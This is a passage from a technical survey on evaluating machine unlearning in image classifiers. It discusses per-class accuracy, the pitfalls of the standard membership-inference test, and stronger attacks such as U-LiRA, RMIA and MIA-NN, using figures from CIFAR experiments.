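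Accuracy on the remaining classes can rise after unlearning. Cheng and colleagues sorted CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into four classes by gender and whether the person was smiling, then used DELETE to remove part of one class from a vision transformer. The model's accuracy on the rest of that class fell from 89.93% to 0%. Its accuracy on the other three classes rose from 90.82% to 93.97%, presumably because it no longer mistook any of their pictures for the forgotten class. Someone who looked only at those three classes would conclude that unlearning had improved the model.

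These figures are not reliable estimates of the damage DELETE does when it removes an ordinary class. The method suppresses the label attached to the forgotten images, and in both subclass studies the siblings carry that same label. The sibling losses therefore follow from the method's objective, on a task Zhou and colleagues did not design it for. When cat and dog have separate labels, suppressing cat leaves dog available as an answer. Neither subclass study's accuracy table includes a retrained model, so the losses are relative to the original model. Retraining would probably keep most of the sibling accuracy, since the sibling images stay in the training set. The digit experiment is the most direct evidence of the three for whole classes, but it supports the direction of the effect more than its size. All three studies show that two models with nearly equal retain accuracy can treat similar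 images very differently.

### Reporting each class

The obvious remedy is to publish the accuracy on each remaining class beside the retrained model's accuracy on that class. This needs no further predictions, since the average already requires one for each test image. It adds nine numbers per method on CIFAR-10, which fit in an appendix, and 99 on CIFAR-100. A study that forgets each CIFAR-100 class in turn would have 9,900 per method.

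Noise is a more serious drawback. A class accuracy of 95% measured on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a 45-point drop would be easy to detect. On CIFAR-100, the standard error is about 4 points for a single class, compared with 0.4 for the average over 99 classes. Variation between training runs adds more noise. In Dolgova and Stich's half-deletion experiment, the standard deviation of the retrained models' accuracy over five runs was 0.2 points on the whole test set and 5.2 points on couches.

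The accuracy drop on the worst class is especially easy to misread. If two equally good models differed on each class by random amounts with a standard deviation of 4 points, the largest of 99 drops would typically be about 10 points. A paper that reports the worst class therefore needs several retrained models to show how large a drop arises by chance.

Grouping similar classes is a compromise. Four sibling classes on CIFAR-100 have 400 test images between them, which halves the standard error compared with a single class, and the result adds one column to the table. Authors have to fix the grouping before the experiment, or they could choose the similar classes that happened to keep their accuracy. CIFAR-100's broad labels provide one such grouping. For datasets without broad labels, Dolgova and Stich rank images by how closely their features in the original model match the average features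 of the forgotten images. They then compare accuracy with the retrained model at each level of similarity.

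## The standard membership-inference test

Membership-inference attacks test whether an outsider could tell that a particular image was in the training data, which none of these accuracies measure. An image the model trained on is a member, and any other image is a non-member.

### Why training images stand out

Training raises the probability of the correct label on the training images, and it keeps doing so after the network already classifies them correctly. New images benefit only as far as the network generalises. Models therefore tend to have higher confidence and lower loss on members, as *P-MIA* (2025) notes. Attacks on a classifier usually look at one of three numbers:

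- Confidence is the probability p_y that the model gives the image's true label y.
- Loss is −ln p_y, so it contains the same information as confidence.
- Entropy is −Σ_i p_i ln p_i, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability, whether or not that class is the right one.

The cat photograph from earlier has a confidence of 94.6%, a loss of 0.055 and an entropy of 0.23.

The classic attack requires shadow models, which are several models of the same design as the target that the attacker trains on similar data. The attacker records their outputs for images inside and outside each training set, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Researchers testing an unlearning method can skip the shadow models because they already know which images the model trained on. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) distinguishes attacks that train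 a classifier from attacks that use confidence or loss values. The standard unlearning test does both by training a small classifier on confidence values.

### The procedure

The usual test has four steps:

1. Draw equal numbers of training images and test images from the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10 this means at most 9,000 of each, because the nine remaining classes have only 9,000 test images.
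2. Run the model on these images and record its confidence on each.
3. Train a small classifier to separate the training images (members) from the test images (non-members). With one number as input, this usually amounts to choosing a threshold.
4. Apply that classifier to the model's confidence on the forgotten training images, and report the share it labels as members or as non-members.

Zhou and colleagues follow this procedure and report the share of the forgotten images that the attack labels as members. For Negative Gradient on CIFAR-10, the attack labelled 372 of the 5,000 as members, so attack success is 372 / 5,000 = 7.44%. Many other papers would instead report the remaining 4,628 images as an "MIA-efficacy" of 92.56%.

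Both fractions leave out how often the attack wrongly labels unseen images as members, so high attack success before unlearning, such as the original model's 99.08%, doesn't prove that the attack can detect membership. An attack that labelled every correctly classified image as a member would score 100% on the forgotten class's training images, but it would also label 97% of that class's test images as members. On equal numbers of training and test images, it would be right 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

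### Three targets

Papers aim for 0%, 100% or 50%, depending on what they report and which images they compare.

The tables of Zhou and colleagues and of *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* give the share of forgotten images labelled as members, so the target is 0%. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports MIA-efficacy, the share labelled as non-members, so the target is 100%. A score of 5% is therefore close to ideal in *Tackling Fake Forgetting* and close to complete failure in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway*, although the two papers use almost the same procedure. Both train a support vector classifier, which looks for the widest gap between two groups, on equal numbers of remaining training images and test images.

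Both targets are right when a whole class is forgotten. A model retrained without that class gives it almost no probability, so its confidence is far lower on the forgotten images than on its training images. Zhou and colleagues report an attack success of exactly 0 for the retrained model in every single-class experiment where they give that figure.

The 50% target belongs to an attack that compares the forgotten training images with unseen images of the same class. A retrained model has trained on neither group, so its outputs have the same distribution on both. With equal numbers of each,

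attack accuracy = ½ × (share of members labelled members + share of non-members labelled non-members)

If the attack's inputs have the same distribution in both groups, it labels the same share s of each as members. Its accuracy is then ½ × (s + 1 − s) = 50%, whatever the threshold. An accuracy far below 50% also indicates a leak, because an attacker could reverse every answer.

*UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in generative models, makes this kind of comparison. It attacks the forgotten and retained classes separately, with training samples as members and validation samples as non-members. In *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2024), Grimes, Abidi and colleagues removed random batches of images instead of classes and tuned each unlearning method partly to bring attack accuracy close to 50%.

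| Score | Images that set the threshold | Images in the score | Retrained model, whole class removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Remaining training images against test images | Forgotten training images | 0% |
| MIA-efficacy | Remaining training images against test images | Forgotten training images | 100% |
| Attack accuracy | Forgotten training images against unseen images of the same class | More images of both kinds | 50% |

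A value of 50% therefore means either that half the forgotten images still look like training data or that the attack does no better than chance. Vahedifar and colleagues warn that chance-level values "do not by themselves prove successful unlearning". For example, the simple attack gives 51.5% on the original model, which has forgotten nothing.

*UNO* also ran a version with the retained class as members and the forgotten class as non-members. For a classifier, the target in this comparison would be near 100%. A retrained classifier is confident only about the classes it was trained on, so the attack would easily separate the two groups without detecting membership.

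The targets also change when researchers remove only part of a class. Liu and colleagues removed half of one CIFAR-10 class, and their retrained ResNet-18 had an MIA-efficacy of 33.92%. When they used influence functions to unlearn the data from a pruned model, it scored 100%, but its test accuracy was only 20.39%, compared with 82.55% for the retrained model. Liu and colleagues sensibly rank methods by their distance from the retrained model, so the 100% counts against that method.

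Cheng and colleagues treat a higher MIA-efficacy as better in their aquarium-fish experiment and report 0.99 for their own method. The retrained model still classified 38.40% of the forgotten training images correctly, so its MIA-efficacy was probably well below 0.99. The higher score suits their stated aim of suppressing the forgotten images as far as possible instead of imitating retraining, but it is weaker evidence that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on those images.

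MIA columns from different papers therefore can't be compared without their definitions. Subtracting attack success from 100 gives MIA-efficacy if everything else is the same, but neither can be converted into same-class attack accuracy. Even two papers that report the same fraction may differ in the inputs, the small classifier and the non-members they use. For example, Zhou and colleagues draw non-members only from the remaining classes, while other papers specify just "the test set", which could include the forgotten class.

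### Why the score repeats forget accuracy

The standard attack has a weakness when a whole class is removed. A model that never predicts the forgotten label usually gives it low probability on every image. Because the attack treats low confidence as evidence of non-membership, it labels all the images as non-members, whether or not the model trained on them. An attack success of zero then adds little information beyond a forget training accuracy of zero.

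The two numbers are linked mathematically. If the model gives the true label more than 50% probability, no other class can have more, so the prediction is correct. An attack that labels an image as a member only when confidence exceeds some threshold above 50% can therefore never find more members than there are correctly classified images:

attack success ≤ forget training accuracy

The CIFAR-10 results of Zhou and colleagues mostly follow this pattern. The attack scores exactly zero on their retrained model, which suggests that it uses confidence in the true label. A retrained network is probably very confident in the wrong class for at least a few of the 5,000 images, so an attack based on the highest probability would have labelled some of them as members.

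| Model | Forget training accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 99.08 |
| Fisher Forget | 68.94 | 59.50 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 12.36 | 7.56 |
| Boundary Expand | 11.32 | 0.86 |
| Negative Gradient | 11.12 | 7.44 |
| Saliency Unlearn (no remaining data) | 9.98 | 11.70 |
| Bad Teacher (no remaining data) | 1.98 | 0.52 |
| Random Label | 0.10 | 0 |
| Retrained model | 0 | 0 |

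The two scores differ by less than two points for ten of the fourteen unlearning results in the full comparison. The attack also does not distinguish between methods that forget well. On CIFAR-100, nine of the fourteen have an attack success of zero, including Random Label, which harms the remaining classes far more than DELETE does.

Boundary Expand is the clearest exception. It trains the model to put the forgotten images in an extra class, then deletes that class. Afterwards the model still labels 566 of the 5,000 training images correctly, but the attack identifies only 43 images as members. At least 523 images therefore keep their old label without the confidence typical of training images. This is probably because deleting the extra class leaves no other class with a high probability, so the old label sometimes ranks first with a low one. The attack does add information here, but it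 makes the result look better than it is, because the model would still recognise a person who asked for erasure in more than a tenth of their training photographs.

Saliency Unlearn breaks the inequality in the other direction, because the attack labels more images as members than the model classifies correctly. The same happens for Fisher Forget on CIFAR-100, with 68.60% labelled as members and 66.00% classified correctly, and for Boundary Expand with a frozen last layer, with 66.62% and 58.44%. All three models are badly damaged and correctly classify only 79%, 75% and 32% of the remaining training images, respectively. Such a model has low confidence even on its own training data, which could push the attack's threshold below 50%.

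Liu and colleagues' MIA-efficacy results show the same redundancy. If MIA-efficacy only duplicated forget accuracy, the two would add up to 100%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, gradient ascent gives 15.22% and 83.23%, a total of 98.45%. Their own method, ConMU, gives 67.23% and 32.92%, a total of 100.15%. The totals stay between 97.7% and 102.2% for all five models in that experiment, including the retrained one. They are just as close to 100% when Liu and colleagues remove random images, which means much of the redundancy comes from the confidence attack itself. Removing a whole class makes the redundancy worse by driving both scores to their limits.

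An attack based on entropy would be less redundant because it ignores the true label. In the cat example, DELETE's target cuts confidence in the true label from 94.6% to zero but raises entropy only from 0.23 to 0.37. However, that attack could count a confident wrong answer as a sign of membership, even in a retrained model. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for using only the forgotten class's logit, and propose an attack on the most similar remaining class instead.

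### A threshold from the wrong classes

The attack is also trained on the remaining classes, although the model may behave quite differently on the forgotten class. Suppose the threshold is 90% confidence, and an incompletely unlearned model gives 40% confidence to the cat images it was trained on and 10% to new ones. Comparing cat images only with each other could identify every training image, but the standard attack would label them all as non-members and indicate perfect forgetting.

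Bad Teacher without remaining data is a real case of this, because of the gap it leaves between the forgotten class's training images (1.98% correct) and test images (18.80%). An attacker could turn the usual reasoning around and guess that an image is a member if the model gets it wrong. This labels 98.02% of the training images as members and 18.80% of the test images as non-members. With equal numbers of both, the attack accuracy is

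½ × (98.02 + 18.80) = 58.4%

For the Bad Teacher model, a rule that uses only the predicted label finds a clear difference between members and non-members, even though the standard attack's success rate of 0.52% looks almost perfect. The same rule would score 50% on a retrained model, because that model gets both kinds of image wrong.

On the original model, the ordinary version of this rule, which labels an image a member if the model classifies it correctly, scored 51.5%. By this crude measure, unlearning made the forgotten training images easier to identify. But an attack that also used confidence might do better on the original model, so the comparison doesn't show that the model leaks more overall after unlearning.

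Thresholds from other classes can also distort the attack's score before unlearning. If the forgotten class is harder than average, the model is less confident about its training images, and the attack misses some of them even before unlearning. Poor fit to the training data can have the same effect. On CIFAR-10, the attack missed 17% of the forgotten class's training images for the original Swin-T and 15% for the original ViT-S, another transformer. The models misclassified 15% and 9.5% of the class's training images, respectively. A low attack success rate after unlearning should therefore be compared with the rate before it.

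### Small changes can reverse the result

The attack can be unreliable even on the remaining classes when the model's outputs for training and test images are almost alike. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) applied several versions of the attack to sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. The version that used only whether the prediction was correct performed close to random guessing, and slightly changing the ratio of training to test images used to fit the attack could change its score to 0 or 1. With other inputs, including confidence and entropy, small changes to the ratio could produce any score between 0 and 1.

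The accuracies of the original CIFAR-10 model show how such a reversal can happen. Suppose an attack uses only whether the prediction is correct, and is fitted on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images from the remaining classes. The model classifies all 1,000 training images and about 953 of the test images correctly. Most correctly classified images are members, so the attack labels every such image a member, and its success on the forgotten class is 100%. With 950 training images instead, the correctly classified images are 950 members and about 953 non-members. The attack then labels every correctly classified image a non-member, and its success falls to zero although the model has not changed.

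Something similar may explain an odd result from Liu and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, they used gradient ascent to make a pruned VGG network forget half a class. The model then classified only 0.44% of the forgotten images correctly, so the attack should have labelled nearly all of them as non-members. Instead it labelled 99% of them as members, giving an MIA-efficacy of 1.00%. The network was too damaged to give the attack much to learn from. It classified only 10.21% of the remaining training images and 10.68% of test images correctly. A reader who took higher MIA-efficacy to mean better forgetting would conclude that this model had forgotten almost nothing.

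Balancing the sample exactly is sensible, but it does not make a weak attack reliable. Papers could show whether the attack is weak by also reporting its accuracy on remaining images not used to fit it. If that accuracy is close to 50%, the attack cannot distinguish members from non-members even in the classes it was fitted on, so its score on the forgotten class means little.

### How the test became standard

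Deep-unlearning papers began using simple membership attacks early. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto used one in *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), as did the papers that introduced Bad Teacher and Selective Synaptic Dampening. In 2023, Jia and colleagues defined MIA-efficacy in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, using a confidence-based attack from earlier privacy research. SalUn reported the same fraction. Zhou and colleagues followed SalUn's evaluation but reversed the fraction so that lower is better, as with forget accuracy.

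Grimes and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2024 and found that the most common attack was a simple logistic regression on loss values. Papers reported its results almost exclusively as accuracy or recall, the share of members found. Both are averages, and an average can hide a serious leak for a few people. If an attack identifies 1% of images with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5%, half a point above the ideal 50%. The attacker would still know for certain whether the photographs in that 1% were used for training.

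The simple test needs only one pass through the images and a classifier that trains in seconds, and it was still in use in 2026. Cheng and colleagues used Jia and colleagues' definition unchanged. Vahedifar and colleagues kept a confidence-threshold attack among their metrics but called aggregate attack accuracy a weak audit, because individual images can remain identifiable even when the attack's average accuracy is at chance. They added U-LiRA, a stronger attack that tests each forgotten image separately.

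## Stronger attacks and attacks designed for whole classes

U-LiRA extends the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which replaces the single confidence threshold with a separate comparison for each image. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes LiRA as the main benchmark for newer attacks that use shadow models.

### One comparison for each image

A separate comparison for each image helps because some images are harder to classify than others. Suppose a network gives an ordinary cat photograph 99% confidence whether or not it trained on that photograph, but gives a photograph of a half-hidden cat 99% if it trained on it and 60% otherwise. If the model under attack gives both photographs 99%, a threshold of 95% labels both as members. The 99% is good evidence of membership only for the half-hidden cat, because the ordinary photograph would get 99% either way.

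To measure the difference, the attacker trains many shadow models, about half of them with any given image (the "in" models) and half without it (the "out" models). The attacker records each model's confidence p in the true label and rescales it:

φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

This turns 99% into 4.6 and 99.9% into 6.9, which keeps differences between very confident predictions visible. The attacker then fits one normal distribution to the "in" scores and another to the "out" scores, and compares how likely each makes the target model's score:

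likelihood ratio = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

For example, suppose the "in" scores average 5 and the "out" scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A target score of 4.6 is then about 3.3 times as likely under the "in" distribution. If membership and non-membership were equally likely beforehand, the image has a 77% probability of being a member.

*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) compared four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. LiRA, using 256 shadow models, did best. A simple loss threshold ranked a random member above a random non-member 61% of the time, but it was hardly better than chance at identifying members with few false alarms. A version of LiRA that needs less computation trains only the "out" models and measures how unusual the target's score would be for an unseen image. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference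 Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of test loss to training loss, so the attack works best on models that fit their training images much better than new ones.

### U-LiRA

LiRA's "in" models do not represent an unlearned model, which trained on the forgotten images and then changed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, therefore applied the unlearning method to the "in" models before recording their scores. For each image, U-LiRA compares two distributions:

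- the scores from models that trained on the image and then unlearned it
- the scores from models that never trained on it

If the target's score fits the first distribution better, the attack labels the image a member of the original training set.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They made each network separately unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images, all from the same class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. They used half as shadow models and half as targets. For each of the class's 5,000 training images, they found 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. The second group had also unlearned images, but not this one, so the groups differed systematically only in whether they had trained on the attacked image and then unlearned it.

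The attack's accuracy on equal numbers of forgotten and unseen images should be 50%, the same as guessing. Hayes and colleagues also set a stricter target, a membership probability of one half for every forgotten image.

Before unlearning, U-LiRA and a simpler attack were both right more than 78% of the time. The simpler attack used one logistic regression for all images and had the advantage of training on labelled outputs from the target model. After unlearning, U-LiRA generally did better, so the simpler attack's results had overstated the protection. Several methods made some forgotten images harder to identify and others easier. Hayes and colleagues attribute this partly to networks unlearning different images at different speeds. A simple method of stopping unlearning at a different point for each image did not solve the problem.

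### RMIA

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) introduced RMIA, which is designed to achieve similar power with fewer shadow models. RMIA divides an image's probability under the target model by its probability under the shadow models, then compares this ratio with the same ratio for many other images. The image's score is the share of comparisons in which its ratio is higher by a set margin.

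*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a doctoral thesis (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), used RMIA with 128 shadow models to test whether models had forgotten a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The result is the probability that a random forgotten image scores higher than a random test image, so the ideal is 50%. The retrained model's result was 50.00%. When images that the retrained model had trained on were compared with test images, the result was only 64.17%, so the gap between ideal forgetting and none is about 14 points. Gradient ascent's result of 60.96% is therefore poor.

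When gradient ascent used only the forgotten images, its attack score was 49.78%, almost ideal, but the model's test accuracy was 5.09%. The attack could not distinguish forgotten images from test images because the model classified both so badly.

### A different question for a whole class

When a whole class is removed, U-LiRA tests whether an output comes from an unlearned or a retrained model, rather than whether a particular image was in the training set. In the original experiment, a model that had never trained on a particular dog photograph had still trained on other dogs. A model retrained without the dog class has trained on none, so the attack compares models that learned the class and then unlearned it with models that never trained on it.

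A model could fail the first test and pass the second. If an unlearned model confidently labels every automobile a frog, while retrained models mostly label them trucks, an attacker can recognise the unlearned model from any automobile photograph, even one it never trained on. But if its outputs don't differ between training photographs and new ones, the attacker can't use them to tell which photographs it trained on. Detecting whether an individual photograph was in the training set requires the same-class comparison described earlier.

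Both questions can matter for privacy. When each class is a person, evidence that the model could once recognize the class shows that the person's photographs were in the training data, but not which photographs.

### How well the attack separates unlearned from retrained models

*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025), a later version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, applied U-LiRA to class unlearning with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table below compares U-LiRA's accuracy with the standard attack's MIA-efficacy and with the results of MIA-NN, a class-based attack that the next part explains. TREW is the researchers' own method, and TREW-2R is a variant that updates only two randomly chosen layers. SCRUB pushes predictions on the forgotten images away from the original model's, and SVD suppresses the feature directions that distinguish the class.

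| Model | Standard attack (ideal 100) | U-LiRA accuracy (ideal 50) | MIA-NN (ideal: match the retrained model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100 | – | 95.27 |
| TREW-2R | 96.35 | 67.72 | 94.67 |
| TREW | 97.65 | 71.12 | 95.82 |
| SCRUB | 85.01 | 71.91 | 10.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.53 | 72.57 | 84.78 |
| SVD | 97.20 | 79.30 | 67.19 |
| Boundary Unlearning | 85.91 | 81.08 | 25.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 96.70 | 84.47 | 28.15 |
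| Random labels | 94.99 | 96.79 | 49.21 |
| SalUn | 96.33 | 97.50 | 9.62 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 100 | 98.32 | 14.19 |

SalUn's standard score of 96.33% is close to ideal, and its accuracy on the forgotten class is zero. Yet U-LiRA distinguishes its outputs from those of a retrained model 97.50% of the time. The ℓ1-sparse method has a perfect standard score and the worst U-LiRA result. Even for TREW-2R, the best method, the attack succeeds about 68% of the time, well above chance.

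These results come from only three unlearned and three retrained shadow models. With so few, an attacker cannot reliably estimate how much one image's score varies between models. That estimate is the main strength of U-LiRA as Hayes and colleagues designed it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues instead fitted the attack to statistics for the class. They tested it on held-out models, which guards against overfitting to one network, but six models are a small sample.

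The published comparison does not report the spread of the U-LiRA scores. The four best methods score within five points of each other, so their order could easily change with other models. The 30-point gap between SalUn and TREW-2R is much harder to attribute to chance. Running the same attack on two groups of retrained models would be a useful control, since its accuracy there should be close to 50%.

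### Automobiles that should look like trucks

A classifier retrained without automobiles tends to label them as trucks, the most similar remaining class. An attacker can therefore distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one if it gives automobiles other labels. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues based a class membership attack on this observation. They now call it CMIA, but in earlier versions of the work they called it MIA-NN, for "nearest neighbour".

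With automobile as the forgotten class, the procedure is:

1. Take a remaining class, such as truck, and fit a small classifier to the retrained model's truck logit. It learns to separate truck test images from test images of the other remaining classes.
2. Apply this classifier to the automobile test images and record the share it accepts as trucks.
3. Repeat this for each remaining class and three retrained models. The class with the highest average share is the nearest neighbour.
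4. Fit a new classifier to the unlearned model's logit for that class, measure the same share of automobiles, and compare it with the retrained models' share.

The truck classifier accepted 90.10% of automobiles for the retrained models. TREW came closest, at 83.63%, followed by fine-tuning at 76.65%, random labels at 35.18% and SalUn at 6.51%. SalUn also fell far below retraining on other data. When the handwritten digit 8 was the forgotten class, the classifier accepted 74.61% of the 8s as 3s after retraining and 7.39% after SalUn. On CIFAR-100, where the nearest neighbour of beaver was shrew, the figures were 74.87% and 6.53%.

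MIA-NN and U-LiRA measure quite different things. SCRUB and fine-tuning have almost the same U-LiRA accuracy in the table, but their MIA-NN scores are 10.24% and 84.78%. TREW nearly matches the retrained model on MIA-NN, yet U-LiRA still recognises its outputs 71.12% of the time. A method can therefore reproduce the retrained model's most likely wrong answer without reproducing its whole output.

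TREW's high MIA-NN score is also partly a result of its design. It starts from the original model's probabilities with the forgotten class removed, p̃, and shifts them towards similar classes:

target probability of class y ∝ p̃(y) × exp(β × s_y)

Here s_y is the similarity between class y and the forgotten class, and β sets the strength of the shift. With β = 0, this is the same target that DELETE uses. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues varied β while removing automobiles:

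| Target | Retain test accuracy | Standard attack | MIA-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 94.35 | 99.94 | 47.2 |
| β = 5 | 94.37 | 98.94 | 76.1 |
| β = 10 (their default) | 94.28 | 97.65 | 82.1 |
| β = 15 | 93.78 | 97.49 | 87.8 |
| β = 20 | 77.67 | 98.72 | 98.6 |
| Retrained model | 94.58 | 100 | 90.1 |

The target without a shift has the best standard score of the five, but only about half of its automobiles look like trucks. DELETE might have the same weakness, although the comparison does not include it and DELETE's training differs in other ways. Another variant, which calculates similarity for each image separately, scored 65.6%.

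β = 15 comes closest to matching the retrained model, which is the standard Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues set themselves. They describe β = 20 as the most robust setting because it has the highest MIA-NN score, but that score is 8.5 points above the retrained model's, which could reveal unlearning just as a low score does.

### What remains unclear about MIA-NN

The published versions of MIA-NN are inconsistent. In the first version, by Wang and colleagues, lower scores were better. RWFT-O, one of their own variants, scored 0.514, far from the retrained model's ideal of 0.001. That version also gives two conflicting descriptions of the setup.

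Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis gives a single procedure, the one above, and treats higher scores as better. The retrained model's score for automobiles is now 89.6%. Boundary Unlearning scored 0.1979 in the first version, and the thesis lists its score as 19.8%, although reversing the scale would have given about 80%. The thesis does not explain the change, so it remains unclear what the first version measured, but the newer figures have a consistent definition.

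The thesis also states that the attacker needs no training data, although its procedure finds the nearest neighbour using models retrained on the remaining training images. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* states this requirement explicitly and adds a test without it. In that test, the original model was trained on one half of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the attacker trained a single reference model on the other half. The attack accepted 83.1% of automobiles as trucks for the reference model, compared with 2.11% for SalUn and 86.1% for TREW.

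These figures give the share of automobiles that look like trucks, not an attack success rate. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also define a game in which an attacker receives either an unlearned or a retrained model and must guess which it is. SalUn's 6.51% is so far from 90.10% that the guess would probably be easy.

### Finding out which class is missing

MIA-NN assumes that the attacker already knows which class to check. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to identify the forgotten class from the unlearned model alone. Some of their attacks compare the model's last-layer weights with those of auxiliary models. Others construct typical inputs for each class and look for a class with unusual predictions. The paper tests five unlearning methods on four datasets, including CIFAR-10, and reports that the attacks can effectively identify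 the forgotten class.

That is a privacy problem if each class is a person, because the model could reveal who asked for erasure, but it is weaker evidence that unlearning failed. Zheng and colleagues note that an attacker with pictures of every class could find the missing class by running them through the model. The same method should also work on a retrained model that keeps an unused output for the class, and their mathematical argument treats a model retrained on the remaining data as the ideal result of unlearning.

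A label-leakage attack shows incomplete forgetting only if it works better on the unlearned model than on the retrained one. However, an unlearned model that matches the retrained one may still reveal the request to forget the class.

### Risks to the images that stay

Unlearning can also make the remaining training images easier to identify. Hayes and colleagues found that two leading methods increased this risk for more than half of those images, so an erasure request could cost other people some of their privacy.

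The usual forgetting tests cannot detect this, because they report attack results only for the forgotten images. A fuller test would distinguish between images the model never trained on, images it trained on and kept, and images it trained on and unlearned. Hayes and colleagues measured the increase after removing parts of a class, so their experiments do not show how large the effect is when a whole class is removed. The concern still applies, because the model must keep the other classes and many unlearning methods continue to train on their images.

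### When a failed attack looks like forgetting

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that researchers too readily treat a failed attack as proof of forgetting. The forgotten images may resemble neither the members nor the non-members used to fit the attack. The attack could then label them non-members just because they no longer look like ordinary training images.

The theoretical argument gives an upper limit on the attack's error, with an extra term that grows as the forgotten images become less like those used to fit the attack. This limit shows that such errors are possible but does not show how often they happen. U-LiRA avoids part of the problem by including unlearned models among its shadow models.

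As an alternative, Sun and colleagues propose statistical membership inference (SMI), which estimates forgetting for the whole set instead of classifying each image. It treats the features of the forgotten images as a mixture:

forgotten features ≈ (1 − ρ) × member features + ρ × non-member features

The estimate of ρ is the share of the forgotten images that look like non-members. If a feature averaged 10 for members, 2 for non-members and 4 for the forgotten images, the estimate from that feature alone would be 75%. SMI fits the means and covariances of many features together, and a variant, SMI-M, compares the distributions more flexibly.

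Sun and colleagues tested this on models retrained without a random 5% or 10% of the training images, so the correct result was to classify 100% of the removed images as non-members. SMI-M estimated about 90% to 94% in their main results, and LiRA gave 84% to 90%. Both figures underestimate forgetting. The experiment therefore supports SMI-M as the more accurate estimate in this setting, but it does not show the opposite error that Sun and colleagues warn about, in which failed attacks exaggerate forgetting.

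The results also mean that a method with an SMI-M score of 90% may be as good as retraining. On CIFAR-100 with 5% of the images removed, a retrained ResNet-18 scored 89.84%, while SCRUB scored 76.34% and fine-tuning 63.01%.

SMI would need changes before it could test the removal of a whole class. If the removed class is automobiles, a retrained model's features for them should not look like a mixture of its features for training and test images of the other nine classes. Unseen automobiles could serve as the non-members, but the retrained model was not trained on any automobiles, so the mixture would have no members.

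### Proof and cost

A successful attack demonstrates a difference between models, but a failed one rules out only the differences that it could detect. This limits U-LiRA and MIA-NN as much as the standard test. A mathematical guarantee can go further. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) explains that if an unlearning method satisfies a guarantee with parameters ε and δ, no attacker's accuracy can exceed

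½ × e^ε + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the limit is about 55% for any attack. But Hayes and colleagues note that methods with such guarantees either do not scale to large networks or apply only to restricted kinds of model. Most methods in class-unlearning tables have no guarantee, so attacks remain the practical way to find their flaws.

Hayes and colleagues also concede that their attacker may be unrealistically well informed, since it knows the training procedure and has access to the underlying data. They defend this choice by arguing that privacy concerns the worst case. For a company deciding whether to trust a method, a strong attack is more useful than a weak one, even if few outsiders could carry it out. The version of MIA-NN with separate training data also suggests that a less informed attacker can detect some differences.

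Computing time is a more serious objection. Fan and colleagues measured 42 minutes per training run and two and a half minutes per unlearning run. At that rate, 256 training runs and 10,240 unlearning runs would take roughly 25 days on the same hardware. The trained networks can be reused for every method being compared, but the unlearning runs have to be repeated for each. *Attribute-to-Delete* reduced the number of trained models to 50 in its own evaluation. SMI-M uses no shadow models. Sun and colleagues report that it takes about four seconds once the features are available, compared with 41 minutes to train one shadow model.

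Testing the removal of one whole class needs far fewer runs than the original U-LiRA experiment, because every unlearned model forgets the same images. At Fan and colleagues' speeds, it would take a little over a day to train twenty separate original models, unlearn the class from each, and retrain twenty models without it. This would allow a much more reliable comparison of methods than three models of each kind.

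## The gap to a retrained model

U-LiRA and MIA-NN both compare an unlearned model with retrained models. Subtracting the retrained model's value gives the same comparison for every other number in a results table.

Many tables use a simpler standard, marking each column with an arrow to show whether lower or higher is better. Zhou and colleagues print such arrows, although they also write that the unlearned model's output should be as close as possible to the retrained model's. The two standards give the same result for the forgotten class, because the retrained model scores zero, but they can give different results for the remaining classes. With a ViT-S network, the retrained model's retain test accuracy was 76.44% and DELETE's was 77.21%. DELETE therefore did better than retraining if higher is better, but missed the target by 0.77 points if the goal is to match the retrained model.

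Recent work tends to judge unlearning by how closely the model matches a retrained one. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* argues that making a model worse on the forgotten images is different from making it behave as if it had never seen them. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis defines unlearning for classifiers by the observed behaviour of retrained models. Vahedifar and colleagues report the absolute difference in forget accuracy between the unlearned model and a retrained one, where older papers would report only the unlearned model's accuracy.

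### The average gap

The paper that introduced SalUn summarised these differences in one number, the average gap. For M metrics, with u_m the unlearned model's value and r_m the retrained model's,

average gap = (1/M) × Σ_m |u_m − r_m|

The usual four metrics are forget training accuracy, retain training accuracy, retain test accuracy and the result of the standard membership-inference attack. The gap is the same whether a paper reports attack success or MIA-efficacy.

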